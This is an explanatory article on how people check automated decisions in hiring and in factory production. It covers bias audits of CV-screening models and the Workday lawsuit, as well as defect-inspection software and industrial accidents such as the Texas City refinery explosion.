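# Human oversight of automated decisions in hiring and production

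## What does it mean to check an automated decision at work?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people check the decisions software makes and change the ones that are wrong. An automated decision is a score, ranking, recommendation or action that software produces about a person, product or process. Examples include a CV's rank in a list of four hundred and the command that pushes a bottle off a factory conveyor belt. The reviewer is the person who checks the decision, such as a recruiter, machine operator or quality inspector. An override occurs when the reviewer replaces the automated decision with a different one.

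Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of checking for decades, mostly in aircraft, power plants and factories. Research on software that sorts job applicants is newer, and many of its concepts come from that earlier work.

### From job advert to rejection

Before anyone applies for a job, software can draft the advert and distribute it across job platforms and social networks. The Council of Europe's *Key AI use cases* lists both uses, along with CV screening, scoring and automated interviews. Randstad (2025), a staffing company that surveys German firms with the ifo economic research institute, found that 70% of the firms using AI in recruiting use it to write adverts and 55% to place them. A recruiter can easily correct the text before it goes out, but the choice of audience is harder to check because the employer has no record of the people who never saw the advert.

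Screening software compares each CV with the requirements of the job and either passes or rejects it. A person can step in at this stage by reading the rejected CVs, if the employer gives them the time and access to do so.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how ranking works at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters look for people to contact about a vacancy. A model predicts how well each CV matches the job posting, and the recruiter first sees a list of the CVs with the highest scores. The recruiter may work through the list, or skip it and search the database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand. On average, a recruiter views about 106 CVs for a job and contacts 23 people. Nobody formally rejects the rest, but a low rank can have the same effect as a rejection by keeping the recruiter from seeing a CV.

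Some employers then add a scored interview. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which applicants record video answers to fixed questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, uses them to score each applicant's fit with the job from 0 to 100. The hiring manager uses the score to decide whom to invite to an in-person meeting, but is free to ignore it.

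The last step is the rejection. An employer can let the software send a rejection to everyone below a cut-off score, or require a recruiter to confirm each one first. This check causes some delay. Once a rejection is sent, the employer discovers a mistake only if the applicant complains or someone reopens the file.

### From sensor to reject bin

A production line runs on control loops. Fresno State's *Automation lecture notes* list the parts of a loop: a goal that people set and store in the system, a sensor that measures continuously, a comparator that calculates the difference between the measured and desired states, and a decision maker. For example, if an industrial oven is set to 180 degrees and the sensor reads 174, the controller calculates that the oven is six degrees too cold and selects more heat, and a valve opens. The loop may repeat every second, so an operator cannot approve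 each correction but can change the target, switch the oven to manual control or shut it down.

A person has even less time to step in when the action is a physical movement, such as a robot arm lifting parts onto a belt. The person can set the arm's speed and the zone in which it may move before the shift starts, but after that can only press the stop button.

Many production lines end with automated inspection. A camera photographs each part, software classifies the part as sound or defective, and an ejector removes the rejects. An inspector can recheck the rejected parts, sample those that passed, or adjust how strict the software is.

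Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people control machines, describes the person in such systems as a supervisor. He divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience, in a text that the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has put online. The list fits hiring too. A recruiter who writes the criteria for a CV screen is programming it, and a badly chosen criterion will produce bad rejections however carefully someone monitors them.

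### How many employers use such systems

Official surveys count firms that use AI, which is only part of the question. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey and found that about 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function. Large firms are more likely to use it, so the share weighted by employment is higher, at 32% for November 2025 to January 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%, so the figures depend on those firms being similar to the ones that didn't answer.

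The Bureau asked about AI use in 15 business functions, including human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). The most common were sales and marketing, at 52% of the firms that use AI, strategy at 45%, and information technology at 41%. Human resources was not in the top three, so at most 41% of AI-using firms, or roughly 7% of all firms, used AI for it. Production was among the functions where firms used AI least, and manufacturing lagged behind other sectors.

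German figures are higher. The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre, surveyed establishments in 2025 for its discussion paper *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* ("Growing use of AI in the world of work"). It found that 62% regularly used at least one AI application, up from 50% a year earlier. In human resources, which includes training and staff planning as well as recruitment, 18% used AI regularly and another 7% were running pilots. Across the European Union, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the Union's open data portal. These figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The Census Bureau asked about use in the previous two weeks, while the Weizenbaum Institute asked about regular use.

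Surveys of AI use probably understate how common automated decisions are. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reprints the Census Bureau's question, which asks whether the business used "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in any of its functions. A plant whose ovens and cameras follow fixed rules can truthfully answer no, and so can an employer whose applicant database filters CVs by keyword. The undercount is likely to be largest in factories, which had automatic controllers long before they could buy AI products.

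### In the loop and on the loop

Two arrangements cover most of the cases above. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Kaya and Bogers count Jobindex as a human-in-the-loop case because recruiters are ultimately responsible for who gets a message. Their example of a human on the loop is industrial robotics. They also mention a human out of the loop, for situations such as collision detection, where people lack the knowledge or reaction time to help.

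Labels such as "human in the loop" describe single steps better than whole processes. An employer may require a manager to approve every job offer while its CV screen rejects most applicants before anyone sees their applications. A human is then in the loop for the offers but not for those rejections.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) that a machine can take over four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday examples. A dashboard of sales figures automates acquiring and presenting information, and software that finds patterns in large volumes of data automates analysis. A decision support tool that recommends an option automates choosing, and a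 robot on an assembly line automates action.

Each function can be automated to varying degrees. The 2000 paper gives a ten-level scale for choosing. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A human in the loop becomes a human on the loop between levels 5 and 6, because the computer no longer needs the person's approval to act.

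The scored video interview is highly automatic in acquiring information (it records and transcribes) and in analysing it (it computes the score with no human involvement). Its level of automation is low for choosing, at level 4 or below, since the manager decides whom to invite. The manager also writes to the applicants, so action is not automatic at all. A camera station with an ejector is highly automatic in all four functions. If it removes a part and then shows the rejection on the operator's screen, it is at level 7.

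The interview tool would move up the scale if the employer automatically refused every applicant who scored below 40. The model and its accuracy would stay the same, but low scores would now determine rejections instead of informing a manager's decision. How much a product automates therefore depends on how the employer sets it up.

The scale is good for describing who does what, but less good for predicting how people will behave. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions often don't match observations.

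### What oversight consists of

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. A recruiter happening to notice an odd score doesn't count as oversight, because the activity is deliberate only if the employer has given someone the role and trained them for it.

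The researchers treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts once the evidence is strong enough. For this to work, the cues have to reach the reviewer, who then has to notice them and interpret them correctly. In their interview example, a warning tool tracks the audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words. A manager who sees a high error rate should understand that the score came from a garbled transcript, disregard the score and judge the applicant's answers directly. Similarly, an operator who sees the share of rejected parts jump just after a cleaning shift might suspect a smeared camera lens.

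To intervene, a reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still possible in the time left. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these, an organisation creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of what it can do. An operator runs the oven by hand after a sensor breaks, or a recruiter reads the CVs that the software could not open.
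- **Error detection.** The person identifies inadequate outputs while the system is running normally and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy.** The person and the system together do better than either would alone. This takes appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

An employer has to know which of these aims it wants a reviewer to meet, because the same reviewer can succeed at one and fail at another. An operator who can safely stop a faulty line meets the aim of handover, even if the controller's settings are better than any the operator would have picked. A recruiter whose job is to improve a ranking has to do more than rescue unreadable files. The definition and the aims are a proposal about what oversight should be, and experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers achieve them.

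### Errors of the system and errors of the reviewer

A system that sorts people or products can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, which is a warning or rejection when nothing is wrong, or it can let through something it should have stopped. On an inspection line, a false alarm is also called a false call, and a defective product that passes inspection is called an escape. A stricter setting usually reduces escapes but causes more false alarms.

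The reviewer can also make a mistake by leaving a wrong decision in place or overriding a right one. The tables show where each error falls, first for a CV screen and then for an inspection station.

| CV screen | Software advances the applicant | Software rejects the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is suitable | Right decision; the reviewer errs by rejecting | False alarm; the reviewer errs by letting the rejection stand |
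| Applicant is unsuitable | Wrong pass; the reviewer errs by letting it stand | Right decision; the reviewer errs by advancing the applicant |

| Inspection station | Software passes the part | Software rejects the part |
|---|---|---|
| Part is sound | Right decision; the reviewer errs by scrapping it | False alarm; the reviewer errs by scrapping it |
| Part is defective | Missed defect; it becomes an escape if the reviewer lets it go | Right decision; the reviewer errs by returning it to the line |

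Research on automation distinguishes two ways of failing to correct a wrong decision. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when an inspector overlooks a crack in a part that the camera passed. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when a recruiter rejects a low-scoring applicant whose CV plainly lists the required licence. Psychologists link both errors to automation complacency (checking a system less than its failures warrant) and automation bias (relying on its output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself).

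A reviewer can correct only the errors in the cases they see. Suppose 1,000 parts, 10 of them defective, go through an automated inspection station. The station catches 9 of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 2% of the 990 sound ones, or about 20. An inspector who checks only the rejected parts, about 29 in all, can recover the sound ones but will never see the defective part that got through. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can find unsuitable applicants but won't see the suitable ones whom the screen rejected.

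Errors are also harder to detect in hiring than in production. A gauge can show whether a shaft is too thick, but no instrument can show whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, and the employer will not learn this from experience because it hired someone else. According to Kaya and Bogers, even Jobindex does not know whether companies hire the people its recruiters contact, and it trained its ranking model on candidates' responses to the jobs suggested to them.

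## What mistakes does hiring software make that a person could catch?

Whether a reviewer can catch a hiring mistake depends on what caused it. If the software has misread a date, anyone who opens the CV can see the error. But if it has learned from thousands of old applications to score some people lower than others, a reviewer can read many rejected CVs and find nothing wrong with any single decision.

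### How a screening model comes to err

An employer wants to know which applicants would do the job well, but it has no performance records for people it never hired. Developers therefore train the model to predict something they can look up, such as who got an interview or who got the job. A model trained on past hiring decisions will predict those decisions, including the unfair ones.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that since 2014 the company had been building software to rate applicants from one to five stars. The developers trained it on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs containing the word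 "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but other differences between men's and women's CVs remained. The models gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Such words act as stand-ins for a protected trait, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law forbids employers to discriminate. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, list places and educational history as other possible stand-ins. They consider removing all of them infeasible and sometimes unwise, because many are tied to achievements that matter for the job.

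The tool also often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs, according to Dastin's sources, five people familiar with the project. Any recruiter could have spotted this fault. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The sources said that recruiters had looked at the recommendations but hadn't relied solely on them, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

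Models also lack context that a person would consider. A two-year gap between jobs may mean the applicant was ill, raised a child or looked after a parent. Software that counts months of employment will lower the score in each case. A recruiter may find the reason in the cover letter, or can phone the applicant and ask.

Applicants adapt to the software. If a program scores how closely a CV resembles the job advert, an applicant can raise the score by copying phrases from the advert, without being any better qualified. Many now let a chatbot do the writing, which makes a well-written CV even weaker evidence of care and skill than it used to be. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters for *Resume-ing Control*, and some felt pushed into using AI themselves because applicants were using it. The recruiters had also come to trust applications less, and some fell back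 on their general impression of a candidate.

### What audits have found

Researchers usually test hiring software by changing only the name on a CV and seeing whether the result changes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. They gave every CV the surname Williams and first names associated with Black men, Black women, White men or White women.

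The software consisted of three embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers calculated how similar each CV was to a job description and selected the top 10%. They also confirmed that CVs from the right occupation scored higher than those from other occupations. The average difference was only 0.0437 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so even a small effect from the name on a CV could plausibly move that CV across the cut-off.

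Three models, each tested on nine occupations, gave 27 tests. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. These percentages count tests, so they don't measure how much more likely a White applicant was to be selected. The sharpest contrast was between Black men's and White men's names, with White men's names doing better in all 27 tests.

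The race result depended on which names the researchers used. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were as rare as the Black names, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The models were apparently responding to how familiar a name was as well as to the group it suggested. An applicant with an unusual name could therefore still be at a disadvantage, and results from one set of names are weak evidence about another.

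Later audits mostly test large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 of these models whether to invite applicants for entry-level jobs to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. They compare this with a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

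Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one by 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts, after initial training, to make models behave acceptably reversed the direction of the bias. A single 2023 model is weak evidence about a whole generation, however. They also used only one prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. The embedding models in the 2024 audit were among the best of their kind that spring and still favoured White names, so the release year can't be the whole explanation.

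*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared scores for the same CVs with and without names, and the results varied even within this single audit. One model scored an underqualified CV lower when it had a man's or a woman's name, another scored a well-qualified human resources CV higher with either, and a third raised the score only for women's names. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses on the kinds of jobs it fills.

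In the figures from Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also gave different answers to the two applicants in a pair in 3,643 cases, or about 15% of the time, although only their names differed. Most of these differences cancelled out, since some favoured the Black name and others the White one, and the overall gap was 3 points. A comparison of group averages would therefore miss how often the name changed the answer for individual applicants.

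Another bias depends on who wrote the CV rather than who the applicant is. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour CVs that they wrote themselves. They had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 CVs from before chatbots were common, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one for the same person and chose which was stronger.

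With statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's figure of 82% means that it picks its own version about 91 times in 100 and the human version about 9 times, a difference of 82 percentage points. No formula fully captures good writing, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs. They found that the models chose their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the human-written one. The preference was weaker and less consistent when the rival summary came from a different model.

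The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each had a human-written and a model-written CV, and the ten CVs competed for four interviews. Candidates with the model-written version were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Instructing GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the CV reduced its preference for its own writing from 82% to 61%, and letting it vote alongside two small models that barely had the bias reduced it to 30%. The models in the main comparisons saw only the summaries and no job advert, so the effect in real screening could be smaller.

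These audits tested general-purpose models. Outsiders rarely get access to the commercial products that employers buy, but Britain's data protection regulator did audit AI recruitment software. It issued nearly 300 recommendations, according to Wilson and Caliskan.

### Errors in one file and errors across many

A reviewer who reads the application can catch mistakes of fact. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reports that Jill Hughes, an applicant in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, claims she was told in some rejections that she lacked a minimum requirement she met. If she is right, a recruiter could have found the error in a minute by comparing her CV with the job advert. A reviewer could also notice that the software had read a career break as missing experience although the applicant explained it, missed a licence listed under an unexpected heading, or given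 a high score to someone with none of the required training.

This only works if the reviewer opens the original. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed also used AI to define job requirements, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates. If a summary leaves out the licence, it will match the low score, and the reviewer will have no reason to doubt either.

Bias against a group usually leaves no such trace in a file. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 40 of the men and 24 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%. A common rule of thumb in American employment practice, the four-fifths rule, divides the lower rate by the higher one and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. Here the ratio is

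0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

The software has rejected 176 women. If it gives points for unbroken full-time employment, which fewer of the women have, then each rejection has a true and reasonable-sounding explanation: the applicant has less continuous experience than those who advanced. Sixteen more women would have had to advance for the rates to be equal, but nothing in the files shows which sixteen. A conscientious reviewer could confirm all 176 rejections one at a time without seeing the problem, which appears only when someone compares the rates.

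If the software gave men and women the same chance of advancing, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. With 50 men and 50 women, of whom 10 and 6 advance, the ratio is still 0.6, but luck would produce such a gap more than a quarter of the time. A small employer may therefore have to pool several vacancies before it can learn much from the ratio. A low ratio is a reason to find out which criterion causes the gap and whether the job needs it. It does not prove that the software is wrong, since the groups may differ in something the job requires.

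A screen can have a ratio above 0.8 and still be unfair. If it advances 20% of White applicants and the gap is the 2.12 percentage points found for GPT-3.5-turbo, the ratio is about 0.89, which passes. Comparing only men with women, or only Black with White applicants, can also hide a disadvantage for one combination of race and gender, such as the one the 2024 audit found for Black men.

Case-by-case review suits errors that contradict something in the application: wrong facts, misread dates, ignored explanations and high scores for unqualified people. Finding stand-ins for sex, race, age or disability requires monitoring results across many applicants, and the employer has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Neither method catches self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote, because employers don't normally record which chatbot an applicant used. To find it, someone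 has to submit two versions of the same candidate's application and compare the scores. The same test shows how often changing a name changes the result. Reviewers can't replace these checks, especially as experiments have found that AI recommendations sway people screening CVs.

### Who answers for an automated rejection

Mobley v. Workday, a case before a federal court in San Francisco, may settle part of this question in the United States. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, sued the company in 2023, saying its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times.

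A Workday spokesperson told ITPro that its tools make no hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that "human oversight" is at the core of the design. The plaintiffs argue that a software company acts as an employer's agent when the employer hands part of the selection over to it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that argument go forward. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported it. In *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Seyfarth expects the decision to expose AI vendors to much more liability. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. For the remaining claim, disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show that the tools produce significantly worse results for protected groups, but not that anyone intended this.

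The age claim was the first to become a group action. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed other older applicants to join it. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday said that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period.

Lin issued her latest ruling on 22 June 2026. According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, she held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. She also allowed the claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian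 American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

In September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, including on grounds of race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this in November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The company argues that the plaintiffs can't show the tools worked the same way on all of them, and that most of its customers never used one of the disputed features, which matches an applicant's skills with those in the job advert. A hearing is due in March 2027.

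No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Employers still have their own duty not to discriminate when they use a vendor's AI. If Workday successfully argues that its customers made the decisions, attention will turn to whether the customers' recruiters considered the rejected applicants at all or only let the software's scores stand.

### Why rejected applicants seldom reveal a mistake

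As Xu and colleagues point out, wrongly advancing a candidate uses up scarce interview time, but a wrong rejection irreversibly removes a qualified one. Because the recruiter never meets the rejected candidate, the software looks better than it is. Suppose 60 of 400 applicants are suitable, and the software advances 40 people, 30 of them suitable. The recruiter meets them, likes three-quarters of them and concludes that the software works well. But it has also rejected the other 30 suitable applicants, half the total, whose files sit unread among 360 rejections. If the employer later retrains the model on the results of those 40 interviews, the new data will contain nothing about the suitable people who were rejected.

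Reading a random sample of the rejected files would help. In this example, one in twelve rejected applicants is suitable, so a sample of 36 would contain about three. But the reviewer would still be judging applicants only from their files, and each mistake caused by a biased criterion could still look reasonable on its own.

Applicants would struggle to supply the missing information. Many don't know that software assessed them, and experts cited by CNA say this is one reason there are few lawsuits. Applicants also don't see the other applications, so they can't tell whether someone with the same record and a different name got through. Even those who suspect a problem may find it too expensive to pursue. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the Workday case told the court that the case's expense and complexity would make individual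 lawsuits unrealistic.

Mobley suspected a pattern after dozens of rejections through the same company's software. Each employer that turned him down saw only one application, so none of them saw the rejections together. Hughes had more specific evidence, because some of her rejections gave a reason that she could check against her CV.

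## What mistakes does production automation make that a person could catch?

A factory can usually find out whether its software made a mistake, but it may find out too late. A robot can injure a person in less than a second, and a chemical process can become dangerous in minutes. Whether a reviewer can help depends on what the machine got wrong, what signs the error leaves and how quickly it does damage.

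### When a camera meets something new

Defects are rare in a well-run plant, so developers often train inspection software only on pictures of defect-free products. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built by researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute. The software converts small patches of each picture into lists of numbers and stores a selection of them. When a new picture arrives, it measures how much each patch's list differs from the most similar stored lists, and a large difference marks a possible defect.

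The developers have to decide what distance is too large. Roming and colleagues hold back an eighth of the training pictures, find the distance that 95% of the values in them stay below, and multiply it by about 1.3 to 1.5 to get the limit. The distance measures only how unusual a patch looks, so harmless grain in wood from a new supplier may exceed the limit, while a dangerous crack that resembles a normal seam may stay below it. An inspector who knows that the plant changed suppliers that morning can explain a sudden rise in rejected parts.

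Researchers compare inspection systems on shared collections of photographs. The best-known collection, MVTec AD from 2019, has become too easy. The system in *NFAD* (2026) scored every defective product higher than every sound one in eight of MVTec AD's 15 categories. On Real-IAD, a harder collection that shows products from several angles, the system ranked a defective product above a sound one in 91.5% of comparisons on average.

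The MVTec AD 2 dataset covers eight kinds of object, including cans, vials, rice and sheet metal. Its makers photographed each under at least four lighting conditions, according to *SuperAD* (2025). When the lighting matched the training pictures, Roming and colleagues' system had an average F1 score of 57.42%, compared with 53.81% for the best entry in the previous year's competition. With mixed lighting, the scores were 54.35% and 51.43%.

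F1 combines precision, the share of marked pixels that really belong to a defect, with recall, the share of the defect's pixels that the software marked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a scratch covers 100 pixels and the software marks 250, including all 100. Precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57, but an inspector who looked at the marked area would still find the scratch. F1 here measures how well the software outlines defects, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that 43% of defective products get through. A factory would have to count missed defective products separately.

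The scores behind the average also vary widely by product. The system scored 88.47% on fabric but only 11.59% on cans, and 0.38% on cans under mixed lighting. Some of the defects on cans are barely visible to the human eye, so an inspector might miss them too. But the system also often missed a broken-off piece of a wall plug or an empty vial. One likely reason is that it compares small patches, and each patch of an empty vial can look like ordinary glass. A person who knows that the vial should contain liquid would see the problem at once.

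### When the light or the material changes

Inspection software can perform worse when the lighting or background in a picture changes, even if the products stay the same. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of one inspection system on the MVTec AD 2 dataset. In underexposed pictures, their ability to rank defective products above sound ones fell by 2.6 and 4.0 percentage points, while overexposure slightly improved it. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, which lowered the performance of several common methods by 1.7 to 16 points.

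Comparisons between collections show larger drops but are harder to interpret. According to *SPARC* (2026), an older method called PatchCore scores 92.7% for outlining defects on MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. The second collection also has different products and more difficult defects, so lighting explains only part of the gap.

In a factory, the change may be gradual, which engineers call drift. Dust settles on a lens, a lamp dims or a cutting tool wears down, and each picture looks much like the previous one. An inspector judging one part at a time could easily miss this, but might notice it on a chart of the rejection rate. Suppose a camera normally rejects 20 of the 1,000 parts it scans in a day. If it rejects 40 one day, either the parts or the camera has probably changed. A day with only 5 rejections is also worth investigating, because a dirty lens may be hiding defects. Chance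 alone would produce either figure less than once in 10,000 days.

A factory could use a general-purpose AI model to inspect its products instead of training software for each one. An engineer gives the model a plain-language instruction and a picture of a sound product, then asks whether the next one is defective. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (2025), Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Bosch tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 263 ultrasound images of electronic components, 32 of which showed cracks, voids or separated layers.

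Gemini's F2 score was 0.37 on these ultrasound images and 0.99 on five categories of the public MVTec AD collection. F2 resembles F1 but penalises missed defects more heavily than false alarms, and here it applies to whole products. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on the ultrasound images scored 0.82 in an earlier test, so the images contained enough information to find most defects. Adding details about the product and its typical defects to the prompt lowered Gemini's score to 0.31.

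Baeuerle and colleagues suspect that the ultrasound images look too different from the everyday pictures such models are trained on. Newer models may do better, but a manufacturer can't rely on public test results when choosing one. Gemini also produced written explanations of its answers that showed some understanding of how the component was built, so a reviewer could read a sensible description of the product next to a wrong verdict.

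### When the sensor is wrong

A controller can work as its designers intended and still cause harm. If an oven is set to 180 degrees and its sensor reads 174 when the true temperature is 190, the controller will add heat. An operator might catch the error by smelling burning or checking a second thermometer.

Operators at BP's Texas City refinery had a similar problem on 23 March 2005, while restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the events in its 2007 report. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. A level transmitter measured the height of the liquid in the tower, but only within a five-foot span near the bottom. A glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years.

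During the night, operators filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%. The liquid was then 13 feet deep, above the top of the instrument's range. One high-level alarm sounded, but a second, independent alarm failed and nobody noticed. In the morning the day shift resumed pumping liquid in, but the control board operator closed the valve that let the heavier product out because he believed he had been told not to send it to storage. The displayed level then fell as the tower filled.

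| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The false reading was believable because operators were used to seeing the level drop as the tower heated up. But anyone who compared the flows into and out of the tower could have worked out that the displayed level was impossible. About 20,000 barrels a day were flowing in, and the outflow meter showed 4,100. The outflow reading was also false, since the valve was shut, but even if it had been correct, nearly 28,000 gallons would have accumulated every hour, enough to raise the level by about 30 feet. The operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it.

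Operators began opening the outflow valve at 12:42 because the pressure had risen and they were concerned that nothing was leaving the tower. Hot liquid started to flow out at 12:59 and passed through a heat exchanger, where it warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded and overflowed at about 1:14. Relief valves sent the liquid to a drum that was too small to hold it, and it shot out of the drum's stack. The vapour exploded about six minutes after the overflow began, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

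The operators trusted a faulty level reading, but they also departed from the written procedure, which required them to put the outflow valve on automatic with a target level of 50%. The displayed level never fell below 78% in the hours before the overflow, so a controller following that target would probably have opened the valve and drained liquid from the tower, even though it relied on the same faulty transmitter. A controller that had learned from earlier startups might have repeated the operators' mistake, because a falling level was normal in those records.

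BP's own investigation listed startup procedures and the application of knowledge and skills among four critical factors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company. Good evidence supports the board's wider view. Operators had reported that the transmitter needed repair, but supervisors put the job off until after the startup. A supervisor signed for alarm checks that technicians hadn't finished. Some employees in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row, according to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. By March 2025, the board had accepted the action taken on 25 of its 26 recommendations. The remaining one would make companies review how changes such as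 budget and staff cuts affect safety.

### When a robot can't tell what is in front of it

In November 2023 a robot that lifted boxes onto pallets killed a man at a vegetable packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The robot's arm grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

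Early news accounts, including one in The Korea Times (2023), said the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from a box. A police official rejected that explanation in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Security camera footage showed the man approaching the robot with a box, which probably triggered the machine. Another officer said the robot didn't use advanced AI and simply picked up boxes. Police told reporters that early evidence pointed to human error more than a machine fault, according to Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*.

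If the police account is right, the sensor may have worked correctly. It detected a box, and the robot responded as it normally does to boxes. A colleague watching would have understood that the man was in danger, but might not have had time to stop the arm. The phrase "human error" also leaves out the question of why the robot was designed so that it could move with enough force to kill while a person was within reach.

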